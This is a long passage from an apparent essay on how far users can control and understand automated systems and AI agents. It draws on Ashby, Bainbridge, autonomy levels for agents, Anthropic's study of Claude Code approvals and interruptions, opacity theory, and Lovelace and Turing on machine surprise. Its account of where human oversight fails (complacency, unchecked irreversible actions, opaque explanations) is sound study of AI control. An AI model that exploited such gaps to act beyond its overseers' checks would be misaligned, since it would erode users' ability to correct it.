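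Samuel may well be right about where a machine's aims come from, but the argument about speed does not depend on the machine having a will. The car heading for the wall has none. Samuel himself credited the computer with a millionfold speed advantage over the brain, which if anything supports Wiener. The intentions that Samuel found in the machine are the programmer's, so they give no control to a user who did not write the program. Samuel's better point is that computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. This is compatible with Wiener's warning about using machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene.

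A user can quickly fall behind when checking a machine's actions. Suppose an AI agent takes 600 actions an hour and its user needs 30 seconds to check each one. Even if she does nothing else, she can check only 120 an hour, or 20%. To check every action, she could get four colleagues to help or slow the agent to 120 actions an hour, but slowing it would lose most of the benefit of its speed.

If a user checks a random fifth of the machine's actions, she has an 80% chance of missing any particular harmful one. She would do much better by checking the riskiest fifth, but she would need a way to tell which actions are risky before checking them.

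### Variety

A user with unlimited time may still have too few possible responses to control a machine. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this limit as the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of different states something can take. Suppose any of D disturbances may occur, a regulator can make any of R responses, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Suppose also that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then even the best regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D divided by R.

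Two disturbances that meet with the same response cannot lead to the same outcome. If there are only two responses, at most two disturbances can share an outcome, one for each response, so eight disturbances lead to at least four outcomes.

For example, an automatic saw might drift to the right by a whole number of millimetres, from 0 to 7, before each cut. The operator can leave it alone or press a button that moves it 4 millimetres to the left. If she presses the button whenever the drift is 4 or more, the remaining error will be 0, 1, 2 or 3 millimetres. No other way of using the button leaves fewer than four possible errors. If she also had buttons for 2 and 6 millimetres, she would have four responses and could keep the error to 0 or 1 millimetre.

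In the example, she already knows the exact drift and has time to act on it, so more speed or vigilance wouldn't help her. However, the law gives only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. For example, a carpenter cutting firewood would be happy with any of the four.

The condition about different outcomes often fails. A roof, for example, keeps out rain, hail and pigeons with a single response. When one response handles many disturbances, a regulator can work with far less variety than the formula implies.

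The user of an AI agent can type any instruction she likes, but working out a good one takes time. If the agent performs 600 actions an hour, she will have time to do this for only a few of them. For the rest, she may only be able to approve or reject.

### Attention

Checking also takes attention, which people cannot keep up for long. The classic account of this is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Its chief irony is that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its human operator, because the system handles the routine cases and leaves the operator with the failures, which are rare and difficult.

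The operator of an automated process is badly placed to supervise it. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention to a display that hardly changes for only about 30 minutes. The operator's skills also deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a process may have become an inexperienced one. And if her employer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how she can judge which of its decisions to accept.

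Some later researchers use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to overrule it. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to remove it. It depends partly on attitude, since people neglect a machine for their other work only once they believe it can be left alone. They watch a less reliable machine more closely.

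If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and one in a thousand is a harmful mistake, it makes a mistake about every 100 minutes. A user who checks a random fifth of its actions will, on average, find one mistake in a little over eight hours of uninterrupted checking and miss four others. She may reasonably conclude long before then that there are no mistakes to find.

Complacency can also affect people who officially make the decision. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help caseworkers decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline to follow up. Caseworkers were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's.

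The control problem is worst with machines that are very reliable but not quite reliable enough. Nobody needs to supervise an automatic gearbox, because it so rarely goes wrong. This suggests using a sophisticated machine for high-stakes decisions only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. That remedy makes the user's lack of control matter less, but it does not restore her control. People do keep some control if the work is divided so that they do a substantial part of it instead of only watching a screen.

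### Five roles for the user

A user's control over a machine depends a good deal on what its maker has built it to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role, from operator at Level 1 to observer at Level 5.

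| The user's role | What the user does | The control she must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Planning, and invoking or approving the agent's actions |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent | Taking over the agent's work and handing it back, with a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | Gives the agent advice, preferences and general direction | Detailed feedback that goes beyond saying yes or no |
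| Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and signs off on consequential actions | Approving or rejecting such actions, and setting conditions for when the agent must ask |
| Observer | Reads logs of what the agent has done | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues imagine an agent with the same AI model and tools at every level, and give it the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The operator searches for reports herself, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what she finds. The collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis for herself, and decides what to do about a paywalled article.

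A user acting as a consultant cannot take over the agent's work, but she can pause it and ask for changes. The agent might ask her what she wants from the final report. If the user is an approver, the agent would propose a casual document in bullet points and wait for her to confirm. A user who is an observer gets only the finished report.

In all five roles, the user sets the overall aim by making the request and can stop the agent. The main thing she loses from one role to the next is control over the course of the work. The operator chooses each step, the collaborator can take back any step, the consultant can change the direction of the work, and the approver can refuse steps the agent puts to her. The observer can affect the course only by stopping the agent.

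The roles describe the control available to a user, who may use little of it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent requests. They also object to treating an agent that earns money by itself as more dangerous than one that earns it after a simple approval, since the risks are similar in practice.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. This is persuasive, but it also means that the user's control depends partly on developers she may never meet.

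The test they propose for an agent's level fits this claim less well. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it counts as Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the user adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. An agent that has to wait for approval would presumably get stuck in the first round, so the test does detect something about its design. But an incompetent agent would also fail that round and get a lower level, even if its user couldn't steer it. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa, for example, needs a person's help but is not necessarily under her control.

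### What users do when they have a choice

Users also choose how much control to exercise. The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Some of the data came from agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models, and for these Anthropic could see only individual actions, which it could not connect into whole tasks.

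By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Users can also let it approve all of its actions automatically, and they can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic measured how often users did each, and compared users by how many sessions they had completed. It counted interruptions by turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

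Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise. A beginner who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse when the agent asks. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something needs correcting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction. This gives the explanation some support, because these users were trying to steer the agent and not just stop it.

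The increase in interruptions does not by itself show that users supervise carefully. If they replace refusals with interruptions, they will interrupt more even if they supervise no more closely than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many of those turns will have needed no intervention, and a user may watch a turn closely without interrupting it. But the figures do not show how many mistakes users missed.

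The comparison also doesn't prove that experience makes people more willing to give up control. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged nearly five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more inclined to trust it from the start. Anthropic mentions that some users may only have been changing a default setting that never suited them, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

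In the other organisations' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because complex tasks had too many steps to approve individually. Claude Code returned some control to users without being asked. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops help users only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic says they may not.

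Anthropic studied its own product and concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a conclusion that suits a company selling agents. It used Claude to classify tasks and judge whether a person was involved, and its privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Manual checks on other data showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower than 87% and 67%. Anthropic reports these weaknesses, and outsiders could hardly have collected the same data. But the results cover only one company's models, and the figures on approval and interruption come almost entirely from software development. The results are good evidence that many Claude Code users stop approving each step, but much weaker evidence that those users remain in control.

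### Is an off switch enough?

One might object that a user who can switch the machine off is in control, even if she does little else. If she leaves it running, she has accepted what it is doing. She can even steer it roughly by stopping it, changing her instruction and restarting it. This is a good way to control a slow machine whose mistakes are easy to undo.

Stopping a machine is a poor substitute for steering it. An off switch is like Ashby's regulator with only one, very powerful response, since the machine stops whatever the disturbance. A shopper wants that outcome when somebody's scarf is caught in an escalator. But a physician who switches off an AI agent still has to diagnose the patient, and a pilot who switches off the autopilot still has to fly the aircraft.

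She also has to notice the problem in time. An off switch lets her decide whether the machine continues, but often gives her much less control over what it does before she uses the switch. The office worker who sent 5,000 invitations with the wrong date might still have been too late with an excellent off switch. Feng and colleagues regard good monitoring tools as critical for an observer, who must be able to tell when to use the switch. But as Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot watch for rare failures for long.

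The user may control the machine better by supervising its plans and results than by approving every step. If the agent's 600 actions an hour belonged to 12 plans, she could spend five minutes on each plan in the time it would take to check a fifth of the actions at 30 seconds each. She would see each plan before the agent acted on it, and could change it as well as accept or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes an automatic alternative to permission prompts, reports that users approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of plans. The difference suggests that many users are reading the plans, though it doesn't prove that they judge them well, since most single actions are probably harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with.

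Supervising plans works only if the agent follows them and the user can see the danger in them. A long, otherwise sensible plan to clean up a customer database may include a step that deletes the only copy of the data. Checking the result would reveal the deletion only after the data was lost. The user therefore still has reason to approve some actions individually, especially those that can't be undone.

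Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a user to check each one. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions by other organisations' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones, and the user could check them all in two and a half minutes. The difficulty is picking them out beforehand. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. If it doesn't, the user has to look through all 600 to find the five.

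This kind of supervision also works better for some tasks than for others. Software developers can run a program to see whether it works, often before anyone else relies on it. Anthropic concedes that in medicine, law or finance, verifying an agent's output may take much more effort. The physician might not discover that the agent had ordered the wrong tests until her patient got worse. To catch the mistake in the plan, she would need to know nearly as much as if she had made the plan herself.

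## Why users do not fully understand the machine

A physician who checks an AI agent's plan needs to know something about the agent as well as her patient. She may know how the agent works, what it will do next, or why it did a particular thing. People call each of these understanding, but often have one without the others.

### How, what and why

The physician can learn to predict the rule-based version of the clinic's program without seeing its rules. An engineer who built the learning version can explain how it adjusts the weight of a symptom after each new diagnosis, but she cannot predict which disease it will rank first tomorrow for a patient she knows nothing about.

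A user can know partly why a machine produced a result without knowing how the machine works. Suppose the program ranks an allergy first and the physician is puzzled. She deletes a faint rash from the patient's entry and runs the program again, and the allergy drops to sixth place. She now knows that the rash made the difference, but she doesn't know how the program combines symptoms or how a rash would change the list for a patient with a fever. She also doesn't know why the program gives a rash so much weight, so her explanation is incomplete.

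How much these gaps matter depends on what she wants to do. She can plan her morning around the program if she can predict what it will do. To justify an allergy test to the patient, she needs to know the reason for it. An engineer needs to know how the program works to repair it.

A person can predict a machine perfectly and still not understand it. For example, someone watching a chess program play, who has a second copy of the program, can know every move in advance but may not understand why any of them is good.

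### Opaque to whom, and when

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter to what someone can know or justify. The relevant elements can differ between people. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a certain step to see that the theorem holds, while another finds the step too trivial to count.

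The definition mentions a time because people learn and forget, as the physician may with the program's rules. The word "all" makes the definition very strict. If the program has 200 rules, it is opaque to a physician who knows 199 of them, just as it is to a patient who knows none. Humphreys leaves it to his readers to define partial and full opacity. For most practical purposes, the degree of opacity matters more than whether the program meets the definition, because a physician who knows 199 rules will rarely be confused by the program.

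Humphreys also has a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand them in practice. The same can be true of AI models. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading them all at one per second, without sleeping, would take 82 years.

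Even then she might not understand the chatbot. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. So a person can have all the elements of a process and still lack the description needed to understand them.

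This also suggests a way around essential opacity. Humphreys accepts that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. People would be no better at following the old calculation, but they would no longer need to. An accurate summary of what a model's billions of numbers do could help its users in the same way, if it left out nothing they cared about.

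### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) divides opacity by its source. Asatiani and colleagues summarise the sources as secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical skill, and the characteristics of learned models. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* equates the third with a variant of Humphreys's opacity, and argues that any policy on opacity should depend on the opacity's source.

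If the clinic's vendor keeps its ranking method secret, the hospital, the physician and the patient do not know how it works, but the engineers do. The vendor could change this at any time by publishing the method, or by showing it to an inspector who promised to keep it confidential.

Publishing a machine's code would do little for a physician who cannot read it. She needs training or an expert who can explain the code to her. The patient is usually worse off, since she has less time to learn and nobody to ask. Asatiani and colleagues cite legal scholars who criticize the European Union's right to an explanation of automated decisions because a company may supply an explanation that is technically correct but useless to the person who receives it. Experts can also misjudge their audience. One business adviser in Asatiani and colleagues' study compared a data scientist's explanation of a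 model to teaching brain surgery to five-year-olds.

The scale and workings of a learned model make it opaque to everyone, including the engineers who trained it. Disclosing how the model works or training its users does not remove this opacity. The makers could replace the model with a simpler one, such as a short chain of if-then rules, but simpler models often make less accurate predictions. Alternatively, they could develop better methods of explaining the model they have.

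A machine can be opaque for all of these reasons at once, and removing one may only reveal another. A hospital might spend a year negotiating access to the vendor's code and then hire somebody who can read it, only for her to find that it shows how the program was trained but almost nothing about why it ranks an allergy above asthma.

### Who knows what

Knowledge of the clinic's program is divided among the people involved. The engineers know how it learns. The hospital knows which past diagnoses it supplied, and perhaps that one department recorded them carelessly. The operators of the outside networks know where those networks' data come from. The physician knows what her patients are like, and the patient knows about a symptom she was too embarrassed to mention.

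The Danish Business Authority, the government agency that keeps Denmark's register of companies, deliberately divides this knowledge among different groups. According to Asatiani and colleagues, its data scientists build a prototype with case workers who know the subject, a steering committee decides whether to adopt the model, and outside consultants put it into service and maintain it. The case workers know things that expertise in machine learning would not have taught the data scientists. One recalled that after a wave of fraud among bakeries, other departments wanted a model that would find more cases exactly like the ones they had seen. He thought it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because the fraudulent companies were now selling flowers or making computers.

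The data scientists were makers, but they were also users, because they depended on software they had not written. They had imported a program called PassportEye to read identity documents, and it returned very bad results until they found that it was sensitive to the angle of the photograph.

If everyone involved in the clinic's program pooled what they knew, they could probably work out why the rule-based version had produced any given list. They could also explain much of how the learning version produced its list, but part of the explanation might be missing because nobody had ever known it. Humphreys similarly notes that scientists have long divided their work so that no one person understands all of it, but that opacity in computing has very different sources.

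Makers of AI models can explain some of their models' behaviour, but usually far from all of it. They can print out every number in a model and still not learn why it gave a certain answer. A partial explanation may still be enough for a particular purpose. A data scientist at the Danish agency said that his team could often explain a model well enough for case workers to use it. It also remains difficult to explain what an AI agent has done. Agents that write software can summarise their own changes, but Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, say future research still needs to ensure that these summaries faithfully explain everything the agent changed.

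### Working with results one cannot explain

Chip designers, for example, can judge a machine's output without knowing why the machine produced it. *The unknowability of autonomous tools and the liminal experience of their use* (Zhang, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) compares two families of design tools at one of the world's largest semiconductor manufacturers. Designers know what output a given input to the traditional tools will generate, but the autonomous tools continually surprise them. According to Warwick Business School's *How new AI tools are changing the face of design*, the company at first used the autonomous tools for only a few parts of a chip and traditional ones for the rest, so the researchers could observe both side by side.

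A chip designer using traditional software places and connects components by hand, one at a time, taking care, for example, that the chip will not overheat. With an autonomous tool, she sets up a range of experiments, lets the tool generate layouts, studies the results and starts again with different inputs. The researcher Aron Lindberg reports in Stevens Institute of Technology's *A.I. Chips Away at How Designers Create Semiconductors* that designers increasingly look at a layout and have no idea why the tool generated it. They know the tool works because they can assess the finished chip.

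Zhang and colleagues call the relationship between these tools' inputs and outputs unknowable, both before and after the tool has run. This seems too strong, because designers would have no reason to run experiments and draw lessons from them if they could learn nothing about the relationship. They do not know why a tool produced a particular layout, and perhaps cannot predict the next one in detail. The study covers a single company, so it cannot show how common this is, but it does show skilled professionals doing complicated work with tools they only partly understand.

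Designing chips with autonomous tools depends on somebody being able to recognise a good chip. Lindberg says that companies increasingly hire software engineers for this work, and that they understand the tools much better than electrical engineers do but understand chips less well. Seidel, Berente and colleagues argue in *Autonomous Tools and Design* that designers need both a detailed understanding of what they are making and the ability to guide the tool. A company that hired only for the ability to guide the tool could gradually become unable to notice when the tool had gone wrong.

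Programmers who use AI agents have an advantage over the chip designers, because they can read the code an agent writes. To test how well programmers understand such code, Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that the student had to write the program. Both ran on GPT-4.1.

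Afterwards the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to extend the game, for example with a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored lower on the questions by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a large difference. The agent users were only slightly better at extending their games, because they had started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse at this. They recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent.

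The students understood less of the code because the agent did the work through which programmers usually come to understand it. One student reported not having to think at all, and others saw no need to review the agent's changes when they could look at the finished page. None of Burrell's sources of opacity explains this very well, since nobody hid the code from the students, most of them could have read it, and the program was small. The code was opaque to them in Humphreys's ordinary sense, though they might have understood it after an hour's reading.

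Reviewing the changes seemed to help somewhat. Six students let some of the agent's edits through by typing another request without reviewing them, and they answered 62% of the questions correctly on average. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. These groups are tiny, and the students who reviewed more carefully already knew more about web programming. They still scored lower on average than the students who had used the chatbot.

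The agent users were worse at recalling what their code contained and at saying what a piece of it was for, but not at predicting how the page would change if someone altered the code. They may have understood their program's behavior better than its structure.

A professional who expected to maintain the code for years might well have read it more closely than students who thought they only had to finish a game. The experiment also used one small web project and an AI model that was no longer new. But an earlier study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. In it, 20 students worked on realistic programming tasks with both an agent and a copilot, a tool that suggests code while the user programs. With the agent, the students' work was on average 35% more correct and took about half as much of their time, but they felt they could understand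 its output better.

### When the machine explains itself

A user who does not want to read the code can ask for an explanation in plain language. Language models, the AI models that produce text, readily supply one, but it may not help her tell a good answer from a bad one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether it does with 301 participants in the United States.

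The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions, and asked a version of GPT-4o trivia questions. They calculated the probability that the model internally assigned to each answer being correct. Each participant then saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, a person who is guessing will rate the correct one higher half the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer in about 75% of such pairs for the multiple-choice questions and 78% for the trivia questions. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher in only about 59% to 60% of pairs. So the models contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did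 not reach the people reading their explanations.

Another 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without making them any better at spotting mistakes. People also responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". Such phrases could be useful, because people's ratings were considerably more accurate in the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability.

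Although matching the wording to the probability improved participants' ratings, their own answers in the multiple-choice experiments were no more accurate. Most participants lacked expert knowledge, so they could doubt the model's answer without knowing the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Another reason to be wary of such explanations is that, for the multiple-choice questions, the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer only after it had given one. The explanation is therefore a case for the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it. A reader may think she knows why the model chose B when she has only learned why B might be correct.

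The study probably exaggerates how much people overestimate language models in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants who were used to better results would have expected too much. The choice of questions doesn't explain as easily why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are now old, and the experiment cannot show whether people are better at catching newer models' mistakes.

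### People have always used machines they did not understand

Users' incomplete understanding may not be a problem. Most drivers manage without knowing how a gearbox works, and physicians even prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Humphreys mentions an old dispute in the philosophy of science about whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its readings are accurate. In everyday life, the user often doesn't need to. A parent can trust a thermometer without knowing why it works, because other people have checked it against known temperatures.

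Users can do without knowing how a machine works if they can rely on what it does. A driver's ignorance of how her brakes work is harmless because the pedal has the same effect every day, she will notice immediately if it doesn't, and a mechanic can then find out why. These conditions do not hold for every machine.

A machine's past behavior helps predict its future behavior only if the machine and its circumstances stay much the same. The learning version of the clinic's program changes with use. Even a machine that does not change can be given a new kind of input. The Danish agency had a model that checked whether documents were signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. Nothing in its performance on real documents had indicated that it would do this.

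Users also have to be able to see when the result is bad. Asatiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that consistently finds qualified job applicants but rejects equally qualified members of certain groups. The employer sees good candidates and has no reason to complain. To discover the fault, someone would have to examine the rejected applicants or find out how the program selects them.

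Patients can rely on trials of a drug like aspirin even when nobody understands how it works, because the tablets in the pharmacy are the same as those in the trial. Users could trust a diagnostic program for the same reason if it did not change after testing, as long as the clinic's patients resembled those in the test. It is much harder to see how they could trust a program that kept learning, since the hospital would soon be using a version that nobody had tested.

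For some decisions, even a very good record is not enough. When the Danish agency refuses to register a company, the owner wants to know what was wrong with the application. If the agency told her only that its model was right 98% of the time, she could not correct the application or show that it was among the 2% the model got wrong.

### Control without understanding

A factory can safely use a robot arm that cannot recognise people by painting stripes on the floor around the space the arm can reach, called its work envelope, and keeping everyone outside them. In terms of Ashby's law, keeping people out reduces the number of disturbances, so the arm's few responses are enough.

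Asatiani and colleagues found that the Danish Business Authority did much the same with AI models. They examined eight projects and conducted 21 interviews between 2018 and 2020, and one of the researchers spent about every other working day at the agency. Its data scientists would use an opaque model if it clearly outperformed the explainable ones, and they then limited what data could go into the model, what it could learn from and what could follow from its output.

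After the incident with the toy animal, the agency added a filter that let only pictures of paper documents through to the signature model. It also refused to use models that keep learning from new cases. It trained each model to a certain level and left it there until the staff decided to retrain it. Case workers could change the threshold at which some models flagged a case, or mute a model. A case worker verified any suggestion that affected a customer before the agency acted on it.

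With the signature model, a case worker can justify a decision without explaining how the model works. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, she can reply that she has looked at it and it is not signed. That is a good reason regardless of what happened inside the model. According to a data scientist, the agency can use an opaque model to detect signatures because a person can easily check the result.

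The agency has real control over what goes into the model and what happens afterwards, but not over how the model turns input into output. It can exercise this control without anyone knowing why the model gave a particular document a low score.

Checking and retraining the models also takes a good deal of work. A model saves less labour if a case worker has to verify its suggestions. Because the models don't learn in use, they gradually become outdated, and retraining them takes regular meetings between data scientists and case workers. These meetings can also help case workers understand the models. One who was not technically minded said that training a model and seeing its output had given him a much better understanding of it.

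An envelope can also miss failures, because people design it around the ones they have thought of. The agency added its filter only after somebody had tried the toy animal. The case worker at the end of the process is supposed to catch any remaining failures, but she is as prone to complacency as anyone who supervises a reliable machine. If she always accepted the model's output, her approval would hide its influence. A team leader at the agency said that it would legally need to present no more than the human's decision in court, but he also wanted to be able to explain the model's contribution.

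The study is stronger evidence that an organisation can work this way than that working this way prevents mistakes. Most interviewees had built or used the models themselves, the agency provided half the funding for the researcher who worked there, and interviews cannot establish how many errors the limits prevented.

The hospital could put its diagnostic program in an envelope too, by freezing the program, restricting it to adults with common complaints, and letting it suggest diagnoses but not order anything. But a physician cannot check a diagnosis at a glance, the way a case worker checks a signature, so she would have to spend more time on it or accept more risk. The hospital also could not use the program for children or for patients with unusual symptoms, including some for whom a physician would most want a second opinion.

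## What it means for a machine to surprise someone

A person who does not fully understand a machine should expect it to surprise her occasionally. Some people also take such surprises as evidence that the machine has contributed something of its own. That is a much stronger claim, because people fail to expect things for many reasons, some of which have little to do with the machine.

### Lovelace's objection

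In 1843, the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers. It had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark amounts to a short argument:

1. The engine does only what people know how to order it to do.
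2. Whatever people know how to order comes from them and not from the engine.
3. So the engine originates nothing.

Lovelace pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to carry out. She even hoped it would determine things that human brains find difficult or impossible to work out. So even on her account, the engine could give its user an unexpected number without originating anything.

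### Turing's reply

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's objection in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed that she had no evidence of a machine that could originate something, but argued that this did not make such a machine impossible. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that originated things, if such a computer is possible.

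Some people claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that nobody can be certain her own original work did not grow out of what she was taught. He preferred to restate the objection as the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, because he could answer that from experience. Machines often surprised him, mostly because he rushed his calculations of what they would do. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

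Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a man or a book. The book is an awkward example, because people who find a book surprising usually credit its writer.

Turing attributed the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone to the false assumption that a person who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone who knows all the rules of chess still does not know whether White can always force a win. Similarly, a programmer can know every rule in her program without knowing what it will print.

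Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. This program would surprise onlookers for a different reason. They had never seen its rules, while Turing knew them and could have worked out any reply with enough time and paper.

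Turing's reply refutes the claim that a machine cannot surprise people because it follows rules. But Lovelace had not claimed this, and every step of her argument is compatible with a machine producing surprising results.

### Unexpected events and changed minds

In *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, Sylvie Delacroix criticises Turing's reply for relying on an ambiguity in the word "surprise". The word can mean any event that a person failed to anticipate. Such surprises are constant because people can store and process only so much information. But some events also make people reconsider their understanding of the world, themselves or their place in it. Delacroix thinks only this second kind has much to do with Lovelace's objection. Turing's mistake about the voltage did not change his understanding of electricity.

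The same machine behavior can cause a trivial surprise or one that changes what the user believes. When a diagnostic program puts a rare tropical disease at the top of its list, the physician may find that she only made a typing error, or she may revise what she believes about the whole district. An automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its user did not expect, can also be trivial or change how the user thinks about the system.

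Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, adds that a thing can surprise people without originating anything, as a rainbow does. Originality does not require surprise either, since her friend's original theorem might not surprise her.

Turing had linked surprise and origination more firmly in a BBC broadcast in 1951. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Delacroix objects that this makes origination depend entirely on the person who receives the result. An attentive mother cannot anticipate what her toddler will do from day to day, but that alone does not make the toddler original. Turing also required the result to be interesting but, as she notes, he said little about what would make it so.

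### Two ways to measure surprise

Two measures from machine learning research roughly match Delacroix's distinction. Shannon surprise measures how improbable an event was, given what a person already believed. If she gave the event probability p, her Shannon surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin that lands heads gives her one bit, and four heads in a row give her four.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an event changes a person's beliefs. For each hypothesis she is considering, her new probability is multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Her Bayesian surprise is the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

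Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book a table for four, and it books for five because her calendar mentions another guest. She had been 90% sure that it follows orders literally, in which case it would do such a thing only 1% of the time. She had given a 10% chance to its guessing what she intends, in which case it would do so half the time. The probability of the booking was therefore

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

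and her Shannon surprise is log₂(1/0.059), or about 4.1 bits. Guessing accounts for 0.05 of the 0.059, so she should now be about 85% sure that the agent guesses, and only 15% sure that it is literal. Her Bayesian surprise is

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.1) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.9),

which comes to about 2.2 bits.

Now suppose she has a device that changes bookings at random, and she knows that it does this 5.9% of the time. When it changes one, her Shannon surprise is again 4.1 bits, but her Bayesian surprise is zero because she has learned nothing about the device.

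| Who sees the booking change | Probability she gave it | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, the first time | 0.059 | 4.1 bits | 2.2 bits |
| The user, the second time | 0.43 | 1.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| An engineer already 99% sure that the agent guesses | 0.50 | 1.0 bit | 0.01 bits |
| The owner of the random device, every time | 0.059 | 4.1 bits | 0 bits |

The agent does the same thing in the first three rows, so the differences between those rows come entirely from what the user and the engineer believed beforehand. After its first changed booking, the agent produces less Shannon surprise than the random device, which has no autonomy in any interesting sense.

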